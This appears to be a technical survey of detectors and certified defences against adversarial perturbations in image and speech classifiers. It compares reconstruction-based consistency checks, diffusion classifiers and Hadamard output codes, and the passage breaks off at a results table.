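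With class sets 20 apart and r = 1, detection is certain for perturbations smaller than 18, and correction for those smaller than 9. With r = 5 these radii fall to 10 and 5, and at r = 10 both are zero. These figures assume the noise in x points directly toward the other class, which random noise in 10,000 dimensions almost never does. Noise of size 5 in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line between the two signals, so it puts x about √(20² + 5²) = 20.6 from the other class's signal. By Theorem 1, detection for such an input is certain below 15.6.

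In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove the result for correction when there is no noise. Their classifier computes the distance from the input to each class set, divides it by r₀ and chooses the class with the smallest result. Each of these numbers is 1/r₀-Lipschitz, which means it changes by at most 1/r₀ times the distance the input moves. For a clean signal, the number for the correct class is 0 and the others are at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r₀ changes each number by less than 1, so the number for the correct class remains the smallest. Yang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict when classes are separated.

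Correction requires searching every class set, but detection requires searching only one. Yi and colleagues count this as an advantage over an earlier method that fits a model of each digit to every image, which means solving ten optimisation problems on MNIST. The case for the detector is weaker if a system can search all ten class sets exactly, because it could then pick the nearest class itself and wouldn't need the original classifier. The detector is still useful if ten searches take too much computation, or if the user prefers a larger radius and can accept that some inputs will be rejected.

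### False alarms and inputs beyond the radius

If an unaltered input lies within r of a clean signal of its own class and the classifier labels it correctly, its score is at most r, so it raises no false alarm. If the classifier mislabels such an input, the detector rejects it as long as r is below r₀, by Theorem 1 with w = 0. This rejection counts as a false alarm because nobody altered the input, but it prevents a wrong answer.

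A perturbation that doesn't change the label can still cause a rejection. If x is at distance r from the nearest clean signal of its class, a tiny perturbation that increases that distance is enough. The guarantee only rules out wrong labels. An attacker who just wants to stop the system from answering may need much less effort than one who wants a particular wrong answer.

Attacks beyond the detection radius may produce inputs that belong to the other class. In the example, a perturbation of 20 in the right direction turns one class's clean signal into the other's. A perturbation of 19.5 in that direction ends half a unit from the other clean signal, where noise also places genuine inputs of that class. The detector receives only y, so it can't determine which clean signal y came from. Similarly, a change that large to a picture of a 3 would redraw it as an 8, and a person who saw only the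 result would also call it an 8.

No other detector can have a larger radius without raising false alarms. If two clean signals from different classes are exactly 2r₀ apart, and x lies on the line between them at distance r from its own signal, then a perturbation of size 2(r₀ − r) along the line moves x to distance r from the other signal. A genuine input of the other class could be identical to this new point, so a detector that never rejects unaltered inputs with the right label must accept the point under the other label. The guarantee is therefore the best possible for inputs that may contain any noise up to r. This argument, like the two radii, goes beyond what Yi and colleagues prove.

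### What the guarantee assumes

Yi and colleagues say that the guarantee needs "mild assumptions" about how the world turns labels into signals, and a well-functioning generative model, which here means a program that can produce the possible clean signals of a given class. The main assumption is that the sets of signals for different classes are well separated. Whether this is mild depends on the data, because the guarantee is useful only if the separation is much larger than the noise.

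The designer also has to know r. If r is too small, the detector rejects ordinary noisy inputs, but each unit added to r reduces the detection radius by two units.

The demand on the generative model is harder to meet. If the model leaves out some clean signals, or the search stops before it finds the nearest one, the detector overestimates the distance. This can cause false alarms, but the detector still rejects any wrong label that an exact search would reject. If the model instead produces signals that don't belong to the class, the detector may underestimate the distance and miss an attack. For example, if a generator for the digit 8 can also draw a 3, the detector may accept the label "8" for an image of a 3.

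A collection of known examples is the simplest substitute for a generative model. If its labels are right, it contains no signals from outside the class, but it never contains every signal in the class. Yang and colleagues note that choosing the nearest class set therefore differs from choosing the nearest example in any finite collection. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the corresponding radius for the nearest-example rule as half the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels. But that radius is measured from the training examples, and a new input may be far from all of them.

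*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds a distance δ to account for the gaps between examples. An input within ε of a class is within ε + δ of the nearest example, and δ is smaller when the examples cover the class more densely. The Iowa detector's threshold would have to rise from r to r + δ to avoid false alarms. By the same reasoning as before, the detection radius would then fall to 2(r₀ − r) − δ. With r₀ = 10, r = 1 and δ = 5, it would be 13 instead of 18.

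Separation between classes doesn't make δ small. As *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, an input can be far from every other class and also far from the known members of its own. It can even be nearer to an example of another class than to those members. So an unusual but legible 8 could have a high score under its correct label.

The guarantee holds for any perturbation within the radius, regardless of how the attacker found it or whether the attacker knew about the detector. It also doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. Even if the classifier picked labels at random, the detector would reject every wrong one within the radius.

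Other certified detectors depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a limit on how quickly a classifier's outputs can change to guarantee that its detector rejects every successful attack up to a given l2 size, but the detector also rejects some unaltered inputs. The same paper describes an earlier framework by Shumailov and colleagues that guarantees every input it flags is adversarial but misses some attacks. On inputs within r of their class, the Iowa detector would avoid both missed attacks and false alarms on correctly labelled inputs. This stronger guarantee rests on a much stronger assumption, complete knowledge of what each class can look like. Xie and colleagues left the design of good generative models to future work and called the problem "important and challenging".

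### Predicting one part of the input from another

Because a class set may be far too large to search, Yi and colleagues also propose a cheaper check. They choose two functions of the input, p and ta. Given the label j and the value p(y), the detector predicts what ta(y) should be and compares the prediction with the actual value. For an image, p(y) could be all the pixels outside a small square and ta(y) the pixels inside it. The score is

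min ‖ta(y) − ta(c)‖ over all c in X_j for which p(c) is close to p(y).

The detector again rejects an input with a high score. The label alone doesn't determine a digit's slant or line thickness, but the visible pixels mostly do. So few clean signals of the class may fit the visible pixels, and sometimes only one does. In that case, a neural network can learn to predict the hidden pixels directly, and the detector doesn't need to search.

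The method needs its own condition on the distance between classes. If c and c′ are clean signals of different classes and p(c) is close to p(c′), then ta(c) and ta(c′) must be at least 2r₁ apart, for some constant r₁ > 0. In the image example, if two digits of different classes look almost the same outside the square, they must look clearly different inside it. (The formula as printed takes both signals from the same class, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

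If p and ta divide the pixels between them, this condition follows from the separation of the full signals. Suppose two clean signals are 20 apart and their visible pixels are at most 1 apart. By Pythagoras' theorem, their hidden pixels must be at least √(400 − 1), or about 19.97, apart.

Yi and colleagues give no theorem for the check that takes less computation, but a guarantee follows if the search is exact. Let "close" mean within r, and let r also be the threshold for the score. The detector then accepts a wrong label only if some clean signal of that class differs from y by at most r in the visible pixels and at most r in the hidden ones. That signal's total distance from y is at most √2 · r. By the same argument as for the full check, the detector rejects every wrong label if the perturbation is smaller than D − √2 · r. In the example this bound is 18.6, compared with 19 for the full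 check. A correctly labeled input within r of its clean signal still raises no false alarm.

The derivation no longer applies when a trained network replaces the search. For most wrong labels, no clean signal of the class has visible pixels close to those of the input, so an exact search would find no candidates and could reject at once. The network still produces a prediction, even though it never trained on this kind of input. If it learned only from pictures of 8s, the separation condition doesn't determine how it will fill in a 3. The attacker can also steer the prediction by altering the visible pixels. Small changes may have large effects, because the predictor is also a neural network and may be as fragile as the classifier.

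A proof for a learned predictor therefore has to bound how much an attack can change the prediction. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) contains such a proof for a related detector, which reconstructs the values in an earlier layer of a network from those in the last layer. Let ε be the largest reconstruction error on an unaltered input. By the triangle inequality, the error on the attacked input is greater than ε if the change in the earlier layer's values exceeds the change in their reconstruction by more than 2ε. Whether it does depends on the network and the attack, so the guarantee doesn't cover every perturbation below a given size.

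## Detectors that rebuild the input from the label, and their results

The guarantee in Theorem 1 requires complete knowledge of what each class can look like. Working detectors only have a program or a trained network that produces examples of the class, so the evidence for them is mainly experimental. Yi and colleagues tested three versions, one on speech and two on handwritten digits.

### Speech

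In speech recognition, the label is a sentence, so a text-to-speech program can turn it back into a signal. Yi and colleagues used Pico2wave to read ten sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* in a female voice. They played the sound in a quiet room, recorded it on a second computer, and gave the recording to Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They then used a published attack to alter each recording until DeepSpeech transcribed it as "he travels the fastest who travels alone", with at most one letter wrong. The perturbations had about 1/3,000 of the recording's power. The background noise had about five times as much power as the perturbations, yet DeepSpeech correctly transcribed all but a word or two of each unaltered recording.

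The detector passes DeepSpeech's text back to Pico2wave and compares the new sound wave with the recording. It measures their correlation, which is near 1 if the two waves rise and fall together and near 0 if they are unrelated. It tries different time shifts, using a stretch of about a tenth of the samples, and rejects the transcript if the highest correlation is below 0.4.

All ten attacked recordings had correlations far below 0.4. Some unaltered recordings did too, and Yi and colleagues attribute these false alarms to DeepSpeech's mistakes. DeepSpeech transcribed six of the ten unaltered recordings exactly and made errors such as "witdom" for "wisdom" in the others. Even a small spelling mistake can change the timing of the synthetic speech, so its waveform no longer lines up with the recording's.

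The paper's numbers don't quite fit this account. In its table, the correlations between recordings and their reconstructions range from −0.05 to 0.03 for unaltered recordings and from −0.03 to 0.06 for attacked ones. With these values, the detector would reject all twenty recordings. But the same table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between the original synthetic speech and the recordings. Speech rebuilt from an exact transcript should match the original speech, so it should correlate with the recording just as well. Perhaps the column for unaltered recordings compares them with speech rebuilt from the attacked transcripts, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

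The test was also much easier than real speech recognition. The same synthetic voice produced the input and the reconstruction, so each sentence had only one clean signal. Yi and colleagues chose this design to keep irrelevant features such as accent constant. With a human speaker, the detector would have to imitate the speaker's voice closely enough for the two waves to match.

### Predicting hidden pixels

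The digit experiments used a network that labels 99.1 per cent of MNIST test images correctly. Yi and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to make nine attacked versions of each test image, one for each wrong digit. This attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would favour the target label, then changes every pixel in that direction by the same amount in a single step.

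The first detector is the cheaper check, which predicts one part of the input from another. It has a small network for each digit, trained only on images of that digit, that predicts a square in the middle of the image from the surrounding pixels. The consistency score is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. The network for 0 had these average scores:

| Pixels visible to the network | Unaltered 0s | Other digits attacked to get the label 0 |
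|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.41 |

The gap is widest when the network is given 95 per cent of the pixels and predicts only a small square. In this setting, attacked 1s and 8s have the highest scores, probably because they have ink in the middle, where a 0 is empty.

Yi and colleagues conclude from these averages that a threshold of 0.10 would separate the two groups perfectly. Their own counts contradict this, because individual images vary widely around the averages. For four of the digits, they report the following error rates with 95 per cent of the pixels visible:

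| Label being checked | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| 7 | 12.4% | 13.6% |

Hiding a band of rows instead of a square gave a similar range of error rates, with up to 21 per cent false alarms and 19 per cent missed attacks. The thresholds differ between digits, and Yi and colleagues chose them to balance the two kinds of error. A defender would need examples of the attack to do this.

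### One generator per digit

The other digit detector is closer to the search in Theorem 1. Yi and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each digit, using generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Each generator turns a list z of 100 numbers into a picture. If the classifier labels an image 9, the detector adjusts z step by step to make the output of the generator for 9 match the image as closely as it can. The score is the mean squared error between the image and that match, and the detector rejects images that score above 0.30.

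This worked much better than pixel prediction. Yi and colleagues tested each of the ten generators on 90 unaltered and 90 attacked images. In total, the generators raised nine false alarms on 900 unaltered images and missed three of 900 attacked ones. The generator for 0 did worst, with 4.4 per cent false alarms and all three missed attacks. The other nine missed nothing, but with only 90 attacks each, their true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent.

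A generator trained on 9s can also produce pictures that aren't 9s. During training it sees only typical values of z, and an unusual list may give a quite different picture. If the search found a list that reproduced an attacked 0, the score would be low and the detector would accept the label 9. To prevent this, Yi and colleagues add a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps z short. With G for the generator and x for the image, the search minimises

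‖x − G(z)‖² + λ‖z‖²,

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. They tried several values with the generator for 9:

| λ | Attacked 0 | Attacked 3 | Attacked 5 | Unaltered 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The images are rescaled so that a uniform grey picture would score about 1. Without the penalty, the generator could partly reproduce the attacked digits, and with λ = 100 its best match scored hardly better than a grey picture. But even without the penalty, all three attacked images scored above the threshold of 0.30, so the detector would have caught them. The penalty may matter more against an informed attacker, who could look for images the generator can reproduce.

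All the digit attacks used FGSM and were not designed to evade the detector. FGSM changes every pixel, leaving a faint pattern that a generator of clean digits can't easily reproduce. That pattern raises the score even under the correct label. Yi and colleagues compared unaltered images that had the right label with attacked images that had the wrong one, so their results don't separate the effect of the wrong label from that of the added noise.

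### Reconstruction inside the classifier

Six months before the Iowa paper, *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) built a similar check into the classifier itself. It used a capsule network, whose neurons are grouped into capsules. The last layer has one capsule for each class. The strength of a capsule's output determines whether the network chooses that class, and the individual values in that output describe what the particular example looks like.

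A second network reconstructs the image from the values of the predicted class's capsule, with those of all other classes set to zero. The consistency score is the l2 distance between the reconstruction and the input. Frosst and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejects 5 per cent of unaltered images. When they altered images of a 6 and a 9 so that the classifier labelled them 1, the network reconstructed both as something like a 1, and the mismatch with the input revealed the attack.

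This detector doesn't need a search, but the attacker can influence the reconstruction because the capsule's values come from the classifier under attack. The guarantee would still hold if the second network could only produce images of the winning class, but training doesn't ensure this.

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested the method against stronger attacks and on two ordinary convolutional networks. One network rebuilds the image from a group of neurons assigned to the predicted label, and the other from all the neurons in the last hidden layer. In the table, the first number is the percentage of attacked MNIST images that got a wrong label, and the second is the percentage that both got a wrong label and passed the detector.

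| Untargeted attack | Capsule network | Ordinary network, label's neurons | Ordinary network, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11 / 0 | 85 / 0 | 64 / 0 |
| Projected gradient descent (many small steps) | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |

All three detectors caught every successful FGSM attack, so the Iowa group's good results with FGSM are weak evidence about other attacks. Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a very small perturbation, got past the detectors 19 to 63 per cent of the time. By the triangle inequality, it should be the easiest to catch, because a smaller perturbation leaves the input farther from the wrong class. The detectors may therefore catch the cruder attacks partly because of the noise those attacks add.

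The results support checking the label. Of the two ordinary networks, the one that redraws the input from the label's own neurons missed fewer than half as many of Carlini and Wagner's attacks as the other. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, a 2020 follow-up, ties the drawing still more closely to the label by training the capsule network so that the drawing gets the same label as the input. It uses this agreement as a further test for attacks.

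The detector also caught errors caused by image corruption rather than by an attacker. Qin and colleagues applied 17 kinds of corruption to MNIST images, such as fog, blur and rotation. Changing the contrast made the capsule network mislabel 92 per cent of the images, but the detector rejected all of these errors. Blur was the hardest case, with 4.1 per cent of the images mislabelled and accepted.

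The detector had more trouble with photographs. Among the standard attacks, it missed the most when Qin and colleagues applied Carlini and Wagner's method to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They attributed this to the l2 distance, which measures visual similarity poorly for colour pictures. They doubted that the detector would suit ImageNet, because a capsule that describes a dog would also have to describe the room or garden behind it. The Iowa detector has the same difficulty, since its class set for "dog" has to include dogs in front of every possible background. Informed attackers also did far better than the standard attacks in the table, even on digits.

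### Comparing reconstructions for every class

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called analysis by synthesis, which reconstructs the image under each of the ten labels and chooses the label with the best fit, without a separate classifier. Each digit has its own variational autoencoder, made up of an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an image.

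An encoder is a neural network, so an attacker could fool it too. Schott and colleagues therefore use the encoders only in training. To label an image, they try 8,000 random lists in each decoder and improve the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. They penalise unlikely lists, which serves the same purpose as the term λ‖z‖² in the Iowa detector. If an image fits none of the digits, the ten probabilities are nearly equal, so a user can tell that the label is unreliable.

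The method comes with a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the label. Let d_y be the distance from the image to its reconstruction under the right label, and d_c the distance to the nearest picture that any other digit's decoder can produce. Leaving aside the penalty for unlikely lists, the right label still fits best after any perturbation of size ε if

ε < (d_c − d_y)/2.

This is the correction radius again, calculated for one image. Schott and colleagues' full formula also accounts for the penalty.

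The average lower bound over the MNIST test images was 0.69 in the l2 norm, assuming the search finds the best match in every class. Schott and colleagues also ran many attacks, including one designed for this model, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The median size of these perturbations was 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network of about the same accuracy. The true robustness could lie anywhere between the bound and the attack results, which differ by more than a factor of three. A detector that used the same decoders only to reject wrong labels could guarantee a detection radius of at most about 1.4, since the detection radius is at most twice the correction radius.

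Many of the altered digits looked ambiguous to people, halfway between the old label and the new one, as the theory predicts for perturbations large enough to bring an image close to another class.

The accuracy of analysis by synthesis fell to 8 per cent under l-infinity attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3, while an adversarially trained network kept 88 per cent accuracy. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an l2 size of 8.4, far outside the range of the guarantee. A version of analysis by synthesis that first rounds every pixel to black or white kept 77 per cent, but the rounding depends on MNIST images having hardly any grey. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a preliminary version of the method labelled only 54 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

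### Diffusion models

Better generative models later made this approach work on small photographs. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. It can also take a class as an input, and then it should predict the noise best if the class is correct. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used this to build a classifier:

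1. Add a known sample of random noise to the image.
2. For each class, have the network predict the noise, and measure the error.
3. Repeat this at different noise levels and choose the class with the smallest average error.

For an ideal diffusion model, the error depends on how the input differs from the known images of the class, with nearby images counting most. The method therefore approximately chooses the class whose known images are nearest to the input. Before classification, Chen and colleagues also adjust the input to make it more probable under the model, which compensates for some of the real model's inaccuracy.

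The classifier had a robust accuracy of 75.67 per cent on CIFAR-10 against informed attackers who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. This was 4.77 percentage points higher than the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. The classifier always gives a label, so it isn't a detector, but its prediction error under one label could serve as a consistency score.

A year later, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave a robustness proof for this kind of classifier in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. They first proved a limit on how quickly the classifier's outputs can change as the input moves. This limit alone cannot guarantee an l2 radius above 0.39, and the average radius in their tests was 0.156.

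They obtained larger radii with randomised smoothing. This method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an l2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 give a radius of about 0.64. The probabilities are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty as in Theorem 1.

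Smoothing needs a classifier that can label very noisy images, and Chen and colleagues derived a version of the diffusion classifier for this purpose. They tested it on 512 images from each of two datasets. The table gives the percentage of images that had the right label and a guarantee of at least the stated radius:

| l2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered images) | 91.2 | 54.4 |
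| 0.25 | 82.2 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
| 0.75 | 54.5 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 38.2 | 32.8 |

The method needs more noise to reach a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and this lowers its accuracy on unaltered images to 77.3 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy falls to 43.5 per cent for the two largest radii.

The guarantees don't cover the attacks in the 2023 experiment. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 size of 1.74. The 75.67 per cent is therefore a result for the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, not a proven guarantee.

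Random noise is a further problem when turning a diffusion classifier into a detector, because the prediction error varies a great deal with it. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced this variation by using the same noisy copies for every class, but a detector that checks only one label has no other class to compare it with. It would need another reference, such as the model's error when it receives no class.

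### Computation per image

The papers report operation counts instead of times measured on the same machine, and their networks differ greatly in size, so the counts allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Work for each image |
|---|---|
| Pixel prediction | one pass through a small network |
| Capsule reconstruction | one pass through a small network |
| One generator per digit | 2,500 search steps |
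| Analysis by synthesis | 8,000 trials and 50 search steps for each of ten digits |
| Diffusion classifier with a guarantee | 100 million to 1 billion network evaluations |

The last figures, which Chen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, look ten times too high. The method evaluates 10,000 noisy copies at each of 100 or 1,000 noise levels for each of ten classes, which makes 10 million or 100 million evaluations. Most of these evaluations are for the guarantee. For classification alone, eight noise levels were enough to maintain accuracy, or about 80 evaluations for ten classes.

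The advantage of checking only one label grows with the number of classes, from tenfold on MNIST to as much as a thousandfold on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues reduce the work on ImageNet by first using a quick test to discard unlikely classes.

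## The case for giving each class a long codeword

Detectors that rebuild the input depend on how far apart the classes are, which the designer can't change when two classes look alike, such as 3 and 8. But the designer can choose the network's target outputs and space them as widely as a communication engineer spaces codewords. A detector that uses these codewords also needs no generative model, because it only compares the network's output with a table of them.

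Most classifiers already use a code, though a weak one. In a digit classifier, the target output for 3 has a 1 in the position for 3 and a 0 in the other nine. Any two of these "one-hot" labels differ in exactly two positions. Their minimum distance is therefore 2, which lets a receiver detect one wrong bit but correct none. The usual last layer, softmax, removes even this protection. It forces the outputs to sum to 1, so an error can never show up as two outputs near 1.

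### Output codes before adversarial examples

Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), gave each class a codeword from an error-correcting code. Each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the input. In their 15-bit code for handwritten digits, the first bit is 1 for even digits and 0 for odd ones, and the second is 1 for 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9. A separate binary classifier, or a separate output of one network, predicts each bit. To label a new image, the system picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the 15 predictions. If the predictions are probabilities b₁, …, b₁₅ instead of bits, it picks the codeword W with the smallest total difference |b₁ − W₁| + … + |b₁₅ − W₁₅|.

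The code has a minimum distance of 7, so the system still finds the right digit if three of the 15 answers are wrong. Earlier researchers used codewords whose bits had a meaning, such as "contains a vertical line". Such codes are easy to interpret but have small distances. In one example, the codewords for 4 and 5 differ only in the bit for a curve that opens to the left.

Dietterich and Bakiri compared learning to transmission over a channel, in which the errors come from too few training examples, poor input features and flaws in the learning method. They did not consider an attacker. With decision trees, output codes were significantly more accurate than a single tree covering all classes on six of eight tasks, and about equally accurate on the other two. On a pronunciation task, the share of letters classified correctly rose from 70.0 to 74.3 per cent. The codes needed much larger models,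 because the questions group unrelated classes together. On a printed-letter recognition task, the trees for a 207-bit code had 332,383 leaves in total, while the single tree had 2,353.

Dietterich and Bakiri's paper also contains a rejection rule. The system withholds the label if the output is almost as close to the second-nearest codeword as to the nearest. They give the example of a machine that reads postal codes and passes doubtful envelopes to a person.

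### A Hadamard code with eight bits

In a Hadamard code, every pair of codewords is equally far apart. Sylvester's 1867 construction builds the code by repeated doubling, starting from the single codeword 1. At each step, half of the new codewords are the old ones written twice, and the other half are the old ones followed by their opposites, with 0s and 1s exchanged. This produces 11 and 10, then 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001, and then the eight codewords in the table below.

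Any two codewords of length L differ in exactly L/2 places. This is true of 11 and 10, and doubling preserves it. Let u and v be two codewords that differ in L/2 places:

- If both have a copy of themselves as their second half, they differ in L/2 places in each half, which makes L places out of 2L. The same holds if both have their opposite as their second half.
- If u has a copy and v has its opposite, the places where the second halves agree and differ change roles. There are L/2 of each, so the total is still L.
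- If u appears once with a copy and once with its opposite, the two new codewords agree throughout the first half and differ throughout the second. The total is again L.

With eight bits, the minimum distance between codewords is 4, so a receiver can correct one error and detect two. It accepts the nearest codeword if at most one bit differs and otherwise rejects the output.

Suppose an image belongs to class C, whose codeword is 11001100. The table gives the distances for an output with a wrong third bit, 11101100, and for an output with wrong third and fourth bits, 11111100.

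| Class | Codeword | Distance from 11101100 | Distance from 11111100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11111111 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 10101010 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 11001100 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 10011001 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 11110000 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 10100101 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 11000011 | 5 | 6 |
| H | 10010110 | 5 | 4 |

The receiver corrects 11101100 to class C. It rejects 11111100, which is two flips from each of A, C and E. If the seventh bit is also wrong, the output is 11111110, which is one flip from A, so the receiver accepts the wrong label.

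One-hot labels for eight classes also have eight bits, and in both codes only 8 of the 256 possible strings are codewords. The Hadamard code is better because turning one codeword into another takes four bit flips, compared with two for one-hot labels. Longer codewords also make a random output less likely to be accepted. The eight-bit receiver accepts the 8 codewords and the 64 strings one flip away from them, or 28 per cent of all strings. With 16 codewords of 16 bits, the minimum distance is 8, and a receiver that still corrects only one error accepts 0.4 per cent of strings and detects up to six errors.

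The first bit is the same in every codeword, so it doesn't help distinguish the classes. A designer can drop it without reducing the distance between any two codewords.

### Use against adversarial perturbations

Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), applied these codes to deep networks under attack. They write the bits as −1 and +1, and each network output is a number between −1 and +1. The probability of a class is proportional to the correlation between the output z and the class's codeword c_k, with negative correlations set to zero:

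p(k) = max(z · c_k, 0) / Σ_i max(z · c_i, 0).

Here z · c_k is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. If every output is exactly −1 or +1, this correlation equals the codeword's length minus twice the Hamming distance. In the eight-bit example, an error-free codeword for class C has correlation 8 with itself and 0 with the others, so C gets probability 1. One wrong bit reduces C's probability to 6/14, or 0.43. If the third and fourth bits are wrong, A, C and E each get probability 1/3. A low top probability is therefore a sign of errors in the output.

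Verma and Swami chose Hadamard codes because these codes have nearly the largest possible minimum distance. By Plotkin's bound, a code with L bits for K classes has a minimum distance of at most (L/2) · K/(K − 1), rounded down. For eight bits and eight classes the bound is 4, which the Hadamard code reaches.

Verma and Swami attribute the extra robustness to the attacker having to move the outputs farther to get from one class to another. With softmax, the two most likely classes get similar probabilities only if their raw outputs are nearly equal, so a small change in those outputs can move nearly all the probability from one class to the other. With a long code, the attacker has to change many outputs. A larger output change requires a larger input change only if the outputs are about equally sensitive to the input under every code, which Verma and Swami report observing on several datasets.

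They also divided the bits among four networks with no shared parameters, because errors that occur together reduce the effective distance. The table gives the percentage of images that each model labelled correctly under attack by projected gradient descent (PGD). All models except the last had ordinary training.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels with softmax | 8.2 | 7.0 |
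| 16-bit code, one network | 42.1 | 9.9 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 92.9 | 51.5 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | not tested | 60.1 |
| Adversarially trained network | 92.5 | 47.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the 16-bit code hardly helped a single network. Splitting one-hot labels between separate networks didn't help much either, with 10.0 per cent. Only splitting the 16-bit code between separate networks produced the large gain. Attacks designed for these models later defeated them, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

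The low probabilities looked promising for detection. When Verma and Swami gave the networks images of random pixels, the top probability was below 0.9 for 98.8 per cent of the images with the 16-bit code and four MNIST networks, but for only 27 per cent with softmax. The top probabilities for attacked MNIST images fell into two groups, high and low. Images in the high group often resembled the wrong digit, while those in the low group resembled no particular digit.

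In *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, Song, Kang and Tay (2021) trained the classifiers for all bits together and encouraged them to differ. They reported accuracy on attacked images up to 14.8 percentage points higher than Verma and Swami's on MNIST and up to 17.4 points higher on CIFAR-10. Both methods always choose a label. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) criticises them for discussing error correction without actively using it in classification, and explores adding a rejection option.

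### Hadamard codes for detection in street scenes

Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, built a detector that uses the contradictions between the bits. They applied it to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, and to object detection, which draws a box around each object and labels it. Such systems help vehicles interpret their surroundings.

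HadamardNet changes only the classification output of a standard network. For each pixel or object, the network outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each bit of the codeword. Training minimises the mean squared difference between these numbers and the codeword of the correct class. The codeword's length is a power of two and at least the number of classes, so 19 classes need at least 32 bits.

In a consistent output, each number equals the total probability of the classes that have a 1 in that position. The whole output is then a weighted average of codewords, with the class probabilities as weights. Real outputs seldom fit exactly, because the network predicts each bit separately. The decoder measures the mismatch in three steps:

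1. It rescales the outputs to lie between −1 and +1, correlates them with each codeword and divides by the code's length. This gives one raw value per class.
2. It finds the probabilities closest to these raw values in l2 distance, subject to the conditions that none is negative and that they sum to 1.
3. It subtracts the raw values from the probabilities to get an error vector. The sum of the vector's absolute values is the inconsistency of that pixel or object.

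For the eight-bit output 11101100, the raw values are 0.75 for class C, 0.25 for A, B, E and F, and −0.25 for D, G and H. The closest probabilities are 0.6 for C, 0.1 for A, B, E and F, and 0 for the rest. The inconsistency is 1.5, compared with 0 for an error-free codeword.

An output's inconsistency can differ from its number of wrong bits. For example, 11111100 has two wrong bits but an inconsistency of only 1.0. An output exactly halfway between two codewords has an inconsistency of 0, although the distance rule would reject it. The detector therefore catches outputs that fit no mixture of classes, but it may accept an output split between two classes.

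Görnhardt and colleagues tested three scores for a whole image. The simplest is the average inconsistency over all pixels or objects, but it tends to raise false alarms on images with many uncertain pixels, which have high inconsistency even without an attack. The regression score corrects for this with a small network that predicts a pixel's inconsistency from its top probability and the entropy of its class probabilities. The score then measures how unusual the image's prediction errors are. The quantile score uses a similar network to predict a level that 85 per cent of comparable pixels should stay below, and measures the share of pixels above it. Both networks train only on unaltered images, so the detector doesn't need examples of attacks.

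The segmentation tests used two collections of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and the more varied ADE20K. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a method by Metzen and colleagues that relabels the pixels of cars. The researchers also added two kinds of random noise. Strengths ranged from 1 to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the detector rejected at a threshold that also rejected 5 per cent of unaltered ones. The Cityscapes figures are for the quantile score and the BDD100K figures are for the average inconsistency.

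| Change to the image | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
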